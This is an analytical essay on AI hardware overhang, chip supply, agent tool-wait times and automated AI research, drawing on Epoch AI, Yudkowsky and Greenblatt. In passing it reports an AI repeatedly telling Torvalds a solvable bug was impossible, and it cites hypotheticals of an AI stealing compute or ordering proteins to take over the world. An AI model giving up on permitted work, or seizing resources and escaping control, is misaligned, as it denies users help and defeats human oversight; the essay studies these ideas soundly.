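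Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the Nvidia GPU that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, whereas the human brain took millions of years to grow about fourfold. Nearly all of the added computing power is in parallel hardware, because heat stopped clock rates from rising twenty years ago.

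Raw computing capacity alone understates the recent growth in AI hardware, because memory often limits how fast a model runs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

At this pace, a sudden increase in hardware has to be very large to put a developer far ahead of the trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold every 17 months, so a developer that got ten times the hardware overnight would be about 17 months ahead. One that got a thousand times as much would be a little over four years ahead.

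Developers could have scaled up faster still if they had been willing to spend more earlier. The cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year, or more than 500-fold in five years, and few investors would have paid today's prices before anyone had a product. Chipmakers were cautious too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the AI boom had begun. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, explains that the industry had lost money by building too much after the pandemic and feared doing so again.

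### Methods and chips raise each other's value

Besides money, engineers needed methods that could use extra hardware. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, most language networks read a text one word after another, so a developer could not spread a long passage over thousands of processors. The transformer's parallel design made very large clusters worth buying. Hardware also limited which methods were practical. Researchers had the basic technique for training neural networks by the 1980s, but large networks became practical only when fast chips became cheap.

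In the simplest model, what a developer gets out of its chips is

effective compute = hardware × efficiency.

If a new method halves the computation a task needs, a company with a thousand chips gains the equivalent of a thousand more, while a company with a million gains the equivalent of a million more. The more hardware a company has, the more it gains from finding better methods. Those methods also make each additional chip more valuable, because it can do more work.

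Gains from faster computers and better algorithms multiply. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* cites this example from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, who credited faster computers with a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms with about 43,000. With the old algorithm, the 2003 computer would have needed about a month. If anyone had known the new algorithm in 1988, the computer of that year could have solved the problem in about 17 hours.

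Sometimes a new training method and a new chip design are each of little use without the other. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that a chip can do roughly twice as many calculations per second if each number has half as many bits. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which implies a four- to eightfold gain. To get it, researchers had to find ways of training with less precise numbers, and chip designers had to build circuits that handle them faster. Little further gain is left, because the numbers can hardly get any shorter.

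Training models to reason at length, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, gave developers a new way to turn hardware into capability. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Other improvements came in the same period, so the method may not account for the whole difference. But the example suggests that a change in training can sharply increase the capability developers get from their chips.

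### What hardware overhang means

There may be more such methods that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Many such systems would then probably exist soon after the first.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented an early version of the argument at a philosophy conference in October 2010. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), starts from a common prediction that processors would become cheaper and more powerful than the brain, and that human-level AI would follow within about two decades. Critics replied that people could have good hardware and still not know how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right.

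Sandberg summarised the answer in *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010). If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have little money left for more copies, and the AI's growth will depend on the supply of chips. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough, so developers will be able to run the first AI faster, enlarge it or make many copies at once. Suppose hardware good enough for one such AI becomes affordable in 2020, and the same money buys twice as much every two years. If the software arrives in 2040, the same budget will run 1,024 copies.

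Sandberg concluded that people who are pessimistic about software should expect AI to come late and abruptly, while optimists should expect it early and more gradually. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, made the same point about serial speed, arguing that if software arrives last, hardware that can run it far faster than human thought may already exist.

AI's development since then fits neither case well. Developers improved the software and hardware together, rather than completing the software decades after the hardware was ready. Their best models have needed some of the largest computers available.

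The term "compute overhang" has become vague. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers used several definitions, and suggests that people avoid the term or define it each time. Some mean all the chips in the world that could run a new AI. Others mean a single developer's spare capacity, or how far that developer could quickly enlarge its biggest training run. The single-developer measures are more useful for forecasting, because no laboratory has access to every chip.

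The term "overhang" can also describe chips that a better program could have used, as in the planning problem. In this sense there is almost always an overhang, since some undiscovered method would surely do more with existing chips. With perfect methods, a small computer might be enough for human-level AI. This is little help in predicting the future unless one can also estimate how soon somebody will find those methods.

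### A modern chess program on an old computer

Chess lets us measure this kind of overhang after the fact. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how well a modern program would have played on 1990s computers. Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine and had it play 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. Hippke then matched each limit to the speed of a real computer under tournament conditions.

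At its full 2019 speed, the chess program Stockfish was rated about 3,400. When slowed to 68 million instructions per second, it fell to 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. A desktop computer with a 486 processor, on sale in 1994, could run 70 million. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips. Desktop computers therefore seem to have been fast enough to beat the champion three years before a supercomputer did. In this case, better algorithms were worth a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

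Hippke didn't use a real 486, and assumed that the 486 had as much memory as a modern machine. The modern program's advantage shrank on even slower computers, because even a good algorithm needs to examine some minimum number of positions. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, and old machines may be unable to run its larger networks. Hippke concluded that if advanced AI depends on special chips, the vast stock of older computers may add nothing.

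The test also leaves out the computation needed to find the program. Stockfish's developers improved it by testing changes over enormous numbers of games on modern computers. A 1994 desktop could perhaps have run the finished program, but developers might not have been able to discover it with the computers of 1994. The same could be true of AI, where testing a new method often takes far more hardware than using it.

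### The slightly weaker system that came first

An overhang need not produce a jump. Chess programmers had a hundredfold or greater overhang in the 1990s, and they used it up over two decades through many improvements, most of them small. The main objection to expecting a jump in AI is that AI developers would also use up their overhang gradually. Before they build a system that makes excellent use of existing hardware, they should already have built one that uses it slightly less well because its algorithms or training data are slightly worse. That earlier system would already provide most of the gain.

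Suppose the best possible method needs only a thousandth of the computation that today's methods need. If one discovery provides the whole improvement, a developer's hardware can do a thousand times as much work on the day of the discovery. But ten discoveries that each halve the computation have about the same total effect (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the system just before the last discovery is already half as efficient as the final one.

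In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant asked whether developers would already have given the spare resources to a less capable AI. The answer was that the ability to use them might arrive all at once. If using the hardware depends on one insight, a slightly earlier system would either lack the insight and gain nothing, or have it and make the jump itself. Giving the resources to earlier systems would then affect when the jump happened but not how large it was.

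*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence passed through every stage in between, but it happened too quickly for other animals to adapt.

That comparison is better evidence that gradual change can be fast than that intelligence has a threshold. If the ten discoveries come a week apart instead of a year apart, people have ten weeks to respond instead of a decade, even though each system is only slightly stronger than the last. The objection is a good reason to doubt a single enormous jump, but it doesn't show that the smaller steps must come slowly.

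Progress has come in modest steps so far. If a company releases a new leading model every three months and keeps to the fivefold annual trend, each model uses about 1.5 times the training compute of the last. Even the largest ideas took time to exploit. Three years passed between the transformer and GPT-3, the OpenAI model that showed how much transformers could gain from scale, because developers had to test each size before paying for the next. A jump would be more likely if someone found a method that works at full scale on the first attempt.

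### How much slack there is in late 2026

The chip market shows little sign of idle hardware. An old GPU normally gets cheaper to rent as better ones appear, but CNAS found that the H100 cost more to rent in May 2026 than it had several years earlier. Epoch AI reported that rental prices had risen about 30% that year. In early 2025, TSMC was using about 70% of its capacity for 3-nanometre chips, one of its most advanced kinds. Since late 2025 it has used nearly all of that capacity or exceeded it, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have booked its newer 2-nanometre lines through 2028 and reserved all the output of a planned Arizona factory that TSMC has not started building.

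Memory is also scarce. AI chips need a fast kind that takes three to four times as much manufacturing capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The price of some ordinary memory rose more than 600% in 2025. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

AI companies used to get more chips by outbidding makers of phones and other electronics, and in 2025 they could still do so to some extent. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's fast memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processors, but only about 12% of the advanced processor manufacturing. A factory that makes phone processors could make AI processors instead, but they would be of little use without the memory and packaging.

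Busy chips can still form an overhang, because their owners can switch them from current work to a better AI. A single developer can do this immediately with its own chips. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It could roughly double either its research compute, by no longer serving customers, or the number of AI copies at work, by stopping research.

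It could enlarge its biggest training run by more than that, since in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments instead of final runs. The largest run in Epoch AI's estimates, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could repeat that run in about ten days at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. Developers may already have done much larger runs without publishing their size, so outsiders can't tell how much of this room for growth is left.

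OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Obtaining all the rest would have increased its compute only seven- to tenfold. At its recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, OpenAI's compute grows that much in roughly a year and a half. Its share has probably grown since, so the possible gain is probably smaller now. Older chips would add little, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also notes. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips sold more than two years ago make up only about 16% of all the computing power ever sold.

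There is more room for gains from added hardware when an AI system is developed in a country with few chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Smuggled chips may provide a third of China's total. A Chinese company that found a much better method could not run it on nearly as much hardware as is available in America. But if it published the method or the weights, as DeepSeek has often done, American companies could run the result on about seven times as many chips.

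So the spare hardware available to a leading American developer seems to offer an immediate twofold gain and perhaps a tenfold gain at most, far short of the thousandfold gain in the 2040 example. There is no similar estimate of the gains from better methods. A shortage of desktop computers in 1994 would have shown that people were using them, but not that a program a hundred times better was possible.

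### Hours, months and years

A developer can add capacity in several ways, at very different speeds. The figures for data centres and chip factories come from Epoch AI and CNAS, and the first three rows are rough estimates.

| Way of adding capacity | Time before it helps | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Better code on the same chips | Hours to months | How much improvement is left |
| Moving the company's own chips to new work | Hours to days | About a doubling, and other work stops |
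| Renting | Days to months | What other owners will give up |
| Buying and installing chips | Weeks to months after delivery | Long waits for delivery |
| Building a one-gigawatt data centre | About two years | Power, construction and chips |
| Building a chip factory | Two to four years, sometimes longer | Machines and ultra-clean rooms |

Renting can quickly add a lot of compute if the owner agrees. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal, which also covered part of a second site, cost up to $15 billion a year. But Epoch AI calculates that five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so anyone who wants to rent a large amount needs the consent of a few owners who also want to use the chips. Yudkowsky has noted that an AI that disregarded the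 law might steal computing time instead.

Buying hardware has a financial limit as well as a physical one. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that spending on buildings and equipment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep buying at an increasing rate after that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings.

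Yudkowsky argued that how long each gain takes matters more than its size, because small gains every hour soon add up to more than a large gain every year. An AI that made itself 0.01% more efficient each hour would be 2.4 times as efficient after a year, about the rate at which quarterly chip sales grow. At 0.1% an hour, it would be about 6,300 times as efficient. That is far more than the gain from a factory that takes three years to build, even if the factory multiplies the supply of chips by a hundred.

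The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a year of hourly gains, or 8,760 in a row. Better code for a fixed model soon reaches a limit. In the tests described earlier, single streams on GPUs ran at 19% to 81% of the ceiling set by memory bandwidth, so perfect code could make them at most about five times as fast. An AI could go further by inventing new methods, but nobody knows how many are left to find, and it usually can't tell within an hour whether a new training method works. The hourly rate is therefore most plausible for the first few gains, while obvious inefficiencies remain.

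### When the first capable system already fills the hardware

The overhang argument assumes that the first very capable AI will need only a small part of the available hardware, but that AI might need nearly all of it. In that case, which AI Impacts describes as the alternative to an overhang, someone develops the software before the hardware is cheap, and powerful AI stays expensive and rare for some time.

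A model that takes a whole cluster to train may need only a small part of it to run. By the idealised formula given earlier, the chips that train a model for 90 days can then run about 150,000 streams of it. *If Anyone Builds It* therefore argues that a jump could happen even if all the world's hardware were in use, because the end of training frees a large number of chips.

The hardware would stay fully used only if useful work took an enormous amount of thinking. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem together wrote about 410,000 tokens a second. That is 5% of the idealised output of such a cluster, or about a quarter if generating text is a fifth as efficient as training. A developer could therefore have run between four and nineteen projects of that size at once. If the next generation of problems takes a hundred times as much computation, a single project will need many times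 the cluster's capacity, and the freed chips will not be enough to run many independent geniuses.

An AI system that uses all its available hardware may also find ways to need less of it. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that such a system might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter-than-human AIs. It cites as evidence that a human uses much less power than a data centre, but this comparison overstates the room for improvement, because a data centre can serve millions of people at once. Still, a system that halved its computing needs would free half its chips without waiting for a factory to make more.

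Some people argued that the danger of an overhang was a reason to develop AI as fast as possible. If each new system needs most of the world's hardware, they said, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of fast AIs, and society has time to adjust. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for moving quickly. If Anyone Builds It calls this a bad argument because a rapid series of smarter AIs doesn't teach engineers how to make an AI care about what its designers want. It adds that Altman's reason proved hollow when he set out to build far more computing hardware.

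The argument for racing works best if the supply of chips grows at the same pace whatever AI developers do, because a delay in AI would then let unused hardware pile up. But the success of AI has driven the supply. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI alone increased its computing power about 17-fold in the next two years. Faster progress therefore enlarged the stock of hardware that a later breakthrough could use. A defender of racing can reply that companies put these chips to work as soon as they arrived, so they were never idle, but chips already in use can run a better model as soon as someone trains one.

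In 2010, Sandberg mentioned the opposite policy of deliberately slowing Moore's law, so that less hardware would be available when a late breakthrough came. He doubted that anyone would want to do it.

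## What faster thinkers still have to wait for

Running a model faster doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for a test to finish or a customer to reply. OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs a model at up to 14 times its standard speed. Suppose an agent takes 100 minutes to complete a task, spending 60 producing text and 40 waiting for programs, websites and tests. At 14 times the speed, producing the text takes 4.3 minutes, so the whole task takes 44.3 minutes and is finished about 2.3 times as fast. Even if the model produced text instantly, the task would still take 40 minutes, which limits the speedup to 2.5 times.

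### Where an agent's time goes

An agent works in a loop in which the model writes some reasoning and a command, a tool such as a search engine carries out the command, and the model reads the result before it continues. *JS²* (2026) reports that the model took 60% to 72% of the time on questions that needed web searches, close to the case above. On short programming problems, where running the finished code is usually very quick, the model took 99.87% of the time.

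*SPORK* (2026) reports that tools took 16% of the time on tasks with simulated business databases, 19% on GAIA (a test of general research questions), and 37% on a harder test of web searching. In the web searches, half of the tool calls finished within 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. The shares also depend on the model and the software around it. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran smaller open models on GAIA for *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026) and found that tools took up to 28.7% of the time.

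An AI agent can spend as long starting up as thinking. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that starting the agent and its sealed-off environment took 31% to 48% of the time in the coding tasks it examined. Running the model took 40% to 45%, and tools took the rest.

All these figures come from set tasks with no person involved. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own daily work. The average request took 4.3 minutes. Tools took 59.8% of the total time and the model took 41.0%. These shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because the two sometimes overlapped.

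The agent spent 92.3% of the time that sessions were open waiting for a person between requests. Some developers left sessions open for days, so Zhu and colleagues also calculated the shares with every gap capped at an hour. Waiting for people then accounted for 64.3% of the time, and the model for 14.5%.

If everything else took as long as before, a model 14 times as fast would speed up the work by these factors:

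| Work | Model's share of the time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Short programming problems (*JS²*) | 99.9% | 13.8 |
| Business databases (*SPORK*) | 84% | 4.5 |
| Harder web searches (*SPORK*) | 63% | 2.4 |
| Coding tasks, with start-up (*AgentCgroup*) | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 |
| Developers' requests (Zhu and colleagues) | 41% | 1.6 |
| Developers' sessions, gaps of at most an hour (Zhu and colleagues) | 14.5% | 1.2 |

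The averages don't show how much tool time varied between requests. In half of the developers' requests, tools took no more than 0.3 seconds, so faster thinking would speed those requests up a lot. The 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute accounted for 85% of the tool time.

Tool time also includes some model thinking. When an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the second agent's work is recorded as a tool call, and a faster model would shorten that too. This effect is probably small in Codex, because about three quarters of the tool hours were spent on a call that agents mainly use to wait for a command already running.

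The model's share of the time also includes a wait before it writes. In a typical Codex step, the agent waits about 3.1 seconds for the first token, while the request queues and the model reads the new text. The model then writes 184 tokens, which takes 3.0 seconds at the median speed of 61 tokens a second. Making only the writing 14 times as fast would cut the total from 6.1 seconds to 3.3, a speedup of 1.8. The queue can get much longer. According to *JS²*, queueing replaces writing as the main delay when many agents share the same machines.

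### Eighteen boots for one line

In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, fixed a bug that left the screen black on a computer with an Intel graphics card. The driver rounded a memory boundary up instead of down, so Linux treated a strip of memory as free even though the card's compression hardware was writing to it.

Torvalds described his repair as basically one line, but finding it took 24 patches, each adding more debugging information, and 18 boots of the computer (note reproduced in Cornelißen, 2026, *Torvalds*). The fault appeared at every cold start and disappeared once the login screen's program restarted, which may be why so many tests needed a fresh boot.

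Torvalds called the work "a debug session from hell, enormously helped by an AI" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The AI wrote debugging code and analysed the output. Torvalds gave no times, but if each boot and retest took three minutes and the AI needed five minutes to prepare each round and study the result, the 18 rounds would take 144 minutes. A model 14 times as fast would cut this to about an hour, but no model could finish in under 54 minutes, because the 18 boots and retests would take that long by themselves.

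A model that needed only nine boots would have halved that minimum. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*, argues that the hard part of such work is deciding which observation will remove the most uncertainty. That depends on judgement. The AI told Torvalds several times that the problem was impossible to solve and that they should just write a report, and a faster model with the same poor judgement on this point would have given up sooner.

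### From mathematics to particle physics

In 2013, Yudkowsky described theoretical mathematics as a field limited only by how fast its researchers think. It is also the field where AI has recently done the most. The lack of waiting is probably one reason, though mathematical work is also unusually easy to check. Even in mathematics, AI agents may have to wait for a computer to check their proofs, as those working on Fermat's Last Theorem presumably did.

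Other fields have steps that no amount of quick thinking shortens:

| Field | Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Running tests or restarting a machine | Seconds to hours |
| Biology | One division of the bacterium *E. coli* in ideal conditions | 20 minutes |
| Biology | One division of many human cells in culture | 1 day |
| Biology | A mouse pregnancy | 20 days |
| Chip-making | Processing a batch of advanced wafers | 3 to 5 months |
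| Medicine | Moderna's covid vaccine, from design to authorisation | 11 months |
| Particle physics | The Large Hadron Collider, from approval to first beam | 14 years |
| Astronomy | The Webb space telescope, from early planning to launch | 25 years |

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on December 18. If the design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived two days earlier. Faster thinkers might have saved more, because the eleven months also included planning, analysis and paperwork. But volunteers received their two doses 28 days apart, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, so those two waits alone took about three months.

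Chip designers face a similar limit. If a batch of wafers takes three months, an engineer who has to see the result of one version before designing the next can make at most four versions a year. Software is much closer to mathematics, since most tests finish in seconds. Its slowest steps often involve physical machines, as in Torvalds's case, or other people.

The collider and the telescope took longest, but physicists and astronomers don't wait that long for every result. A working instrument produces data for years, and many groups can study the same data at once. Researchers face another long wait when a question needs an instrument that nobody has built.

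### Slow hands and closed laboratories

Critics of fast-takeoff arguments have long objected that fast thinking is of little use without fast sensors to observe the world and fast manipulators to act on it. Yudkowsky took the objection seriously, noting that sensors and manipulators have tended to improve more slowly than computers. If that continued, fast-thinking researchers would soon spend their time waiting for clumsy robotic hands. He expected that doubling the speed of all astronomers, and changing nothing else, would only make them more frustrated about telescope time.

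His first reply was that investment would move to the slow part. Nobody can buy faster thinking for researchers today, so there has been little reason to buy equipment that works faster than they can direct it. Faster models would strengthen the incentive. In the 100-minute task, halving the time spent on tools saves 20 minutes out of 100 with the ordinary model and 20 out of 44 with the fast one. Engineers are already working on these delays. *SPORK* describes recent systems that try to overlap thinking and tool use so that an agent waits less for each result.

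Scientific instruments can also improve very quickly when there is enough demand. The cost of reading a human genome fell 100,000-fold in fifteen years, from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000. Halving every two years, as in a common version of Moore's law, would have reduced it about 180-fold.

Yudkowsky argued that thinking, rather than sensors or manipulators, limits most areas of research. He pointed out that most laboratories close at night, which they would not do if their instruments were slowing the work. Particle physicists and astronomers, by contrast, schedule every minute on their machines.

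Experiments may continue after researchers leave a laboratory for the night, as cells grow in incubators and sequencing machines finish their runs. A closed laboratory is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that its instruments have time to spare. If a culture needs until morning to grow, the researchers don't delay the project by going home.

When researchers go home at night, a laboratory loses their manual work as well as their thinking. Staff who never slept could work about four times the usual hours and might speed up a laboratory by as much. Much of that gain would come from extra hours of moving samples and operating machines, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. Suppose a laboratory closes every night, and a round of work fills its eight-hour day with two hours of thinking, three of handling samples and three of waiting for a machine. A researcher who thought a hundred times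 faster would still need just over six hours, a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

In measured sessions, coding agents spent 92.3% of the time a session was open waiting for people. The agents could do more work in that time, but we can't tell from the idle time how much sooner a project would finish. Removing the people would not necessarily make the work 13 times as fast, because a developer who leaves a session open may be asleep, working on something else or running an experiment that the next request depends on.

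The test can also mislead in the other direction. Astronomers have recently asked for about nine times as many hours on the Webb telescope as are available, so it isn't idle. Better thinking could still help them choose more informative targets or learn more from the images they already have.

Yudkowsky accepted that even if investment shifts to the bottleneck, building new instruments takes much longer than writing a better algorithm. He compared this lag to the delayed neutrons that kept the first nuclear reactor from running away. The lag could prevent an AI from improving explosively for as long as the AI needed new data or equipment.

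He answered that an AI might find a fast way to turn its ideas into equipment. If it could work out the shapes of proteins by thinking alone, it could order custom proteins by email from laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours, and use the proteins to build molecular machines. He thought this kind of nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon" after a solution to protein structure prediction.

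In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Six years later, the molecular factories Yudkowsky described do not exist. This is evidence against a short path from predicting protein shapes to building such factories, though not a full test, because he imagined a superintelligence using the predictions. AlphaFold also depended on experiments, since it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had spent half a century measuring.

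A wait feels longer to a faster mind. Yudkowsky joked about an AI that takes over the world in four days but complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins. That would require thinking almost two million times as fast as a person. Ultrafast writes about 75 times as fast as a person reads, so by that rough measure a 72-hour delivery would feel like about seven months. Yudkowsky preferred to picture a fast AI as a whole civilisation in a box with slow internet access. It would use the time to look for quicker ways to act, so the wait might not look very long from outside.

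### Thinking instead of waiting

The If Anyone Builds It article *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that minds running a thousand times faster wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But it argues that thinking can often replace waiting. A good reasoner may find the answer in old data, think of a quicker test, combine several tests into one, or build a device that works whichever theory is right.

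If Anyone Builds It uses Einstein's general theory of relativity as its main example of progress from old data. Astronomers first tested the theory on new observations in 1919, by measuring how the sun bends starlight. The book counts this as an eight-year wait that held up no real progress, because the theory already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Eight years is right if the wait began in 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of half the correct bending. He corrected it in 1915 by working out the rest of the theory, before anyone had successfully measured the effect. That supports the argument, but his thinking also relied on slow observation, since astronomers had needed more than a century of records to establish the oddity in Mercury's orbit.

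There is some direct evidence that AI agents act less when they think more. Yuan and colleagues ran Google's open model Gemma on data analysis tasks with its reasoning switched on and off. It averaged 18 rounds of tool use per task with reasoning and 109 without. Much of the difference came from failed attempts to edit files. Without reasoning, the model made 2,757 attempts and failed 95% of the time, often repeating the same mistake. The gap was smaller with another model, Qwen. Reasoning can therefore prevent many pointless actions, but replacing an informative action is harder.

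Simulation has gone furthest in chip design, where engineers test a chip in software for months before they pay to make it. Even so, only 14% of projects in a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens got a chip right on the first attempt. Engineers know the physics of a transistor far better than anyone knows the chemistry of a living cell, so simulations will probably replace a smaller share of the experiments in biology. Simulations also take computing time, which an AI that thinks faster doesn't shorten unless it finds a better method.

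Running experiments in parallel saves time, but it requires many more experiments when each one depends on the result of the last. Suppose an experiment takes a week and has four possible results, each of which calls for a different next experiment. If none of the next experiments needs material from the first, a laboratory could run all five at once. It would then do two weeks' work in one, with five experiments instead of two. Doing three weeks' work in one would take 21 experiments, and doing ten weeks' work in one would take about 350,000. Good thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. If the researchers can rule out two of the four results in advance at every stage, doing ten weeks' work in one takes 1,023 experiments.

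Today's coding agents usually ask for one result at a time; Zhu and colleagues found an average of 1.2 tool calls per step. Agents could therefore save time by asking for more results at once, even without a faster model. Medicine has less room to save time this way. Moderna tested its vaccine on 30,000 volunteers and had to wait until enough of them caught covid. Twice as many volunteers would have cut that wait by about half, but the trial would still have needed four weeks between doses and two months of safety data.

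The Human Genome Project shows how much people can speed up work when they keep improving its slowest step. If Anyone Builds It notes that the project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, and that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. The rate of work rose sharply, but the project took only 13% less time than planned because the better equipment came late. A faster thinker might have designed the equipment sooner, but would still have had to build and test it.

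Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone could produce that tenfold speedup only if thinking now takes up at least 90% of the time. Otherwise, the waits have to shrink too. A tenfold speedup would have taken Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine from design to authorisation in 34 days, but its two doses were given 28 days apart.

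## AI research done by fast AI systems

Fast AI systems could do AI research that leads to still faster systems. If gains from speed or hardware accelerate this research, even small gains might build into large ones. How far this goes depends on how much of AI research consists of thinking and on how well extra thinking can make up for a limited supply of chips.

### The speed explosion

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described how machines that do research might improve their own computers at an ever-increasing rate. Yudkowsky gave the argument its simplest form in 1996. Suppose AIs that think as fast as human engineers need two years to design chips that run twice as fast. On the new chips they need only one year for the next doubling, because two years of their own time now pass in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the total time is

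2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years,

after which the chips would be infinitely fast. That is impossible, so at least one premise must fail, and the amount of acceleration beforehand depends on which one it is.

The weakest premise is that the two years are spent entirely on thinking. If making and testing the chip takes one of those years, the first four doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years, and no later doubling takes less than a year. The gain is large, but not an explosion. After ten years the chips are 256 times as fast, compared with 32 times if every doubling takes two years.

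The argument also depends on better chips making each AI think faster, but clock rates have hardly risen for twenty years. Better chips would now mostly let more AI researchers run at once, and a larger group loses some of its effort to duplicated work.

The number of researchers needed to double the transistors on a chip has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, or roughly 14% per doubling. If that trend continued and nothing else went wrong, the rising difficulty would lengthen the series only from four years to 4.7.

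### Three imaginary companies

Better software needs no new factory. The recent debate is therefore mostly about how fast AI could improve if the chips stayed the same and only the research staff changed. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), approached this by comparing three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
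|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

An H100-year is the work one H100 chip does in a year. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AIs doing its research, each working 50 times as fast as a person.

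Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guessed that NormalCorp would match everything SlowCorp achieved in at most about a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so Greenblatt expected it to speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold, with a best guess of about 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp would do hardly any better, has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at just the amount companies happen to have now.

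The factor of 50 includes faster thinking, a factor of three for working around the clock, and a further gain from AIs sharing information easily and giving simple jobs to quicker models. Greenblatt assumed that each AI researcher would run on about ten H100s, so all 200,000 of them would use a fifth of the company's chips.

Greenblatt considered several reasons why the two steps might not match. Crowding gets worse as a company grows, so the comparison gives AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff but makes SlowCorp only five times smaller. With the crowding Greenblatt assumed, each difference in staff is worth a factor of about three. A week is also so short that people may spend much of it getting started. Finally, SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp only raises everyone else to their level. If a few people have most of the important ideas, losing them could hurt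 more than improving the others helps.

The most serious difficulty is that AI companies may already have about as much labour as their chips can support, so adding more might achieve little. A farmer with a hundred times less water will grow far less wheat, but a hundred times more water on the same land will hardly help. Greenblatt replied that the computing power available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and at no point did labour or compute become useless. Companies also can't hire people who think faster than humans at any price, so they didn't choose human speed because it was best.

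Greenblatt added a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have only median researchers, but have as many chips as we do. They could imagine the same three companies, and their AutomatedCorp would look much like our NormalCorp. They would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers would be of little use.

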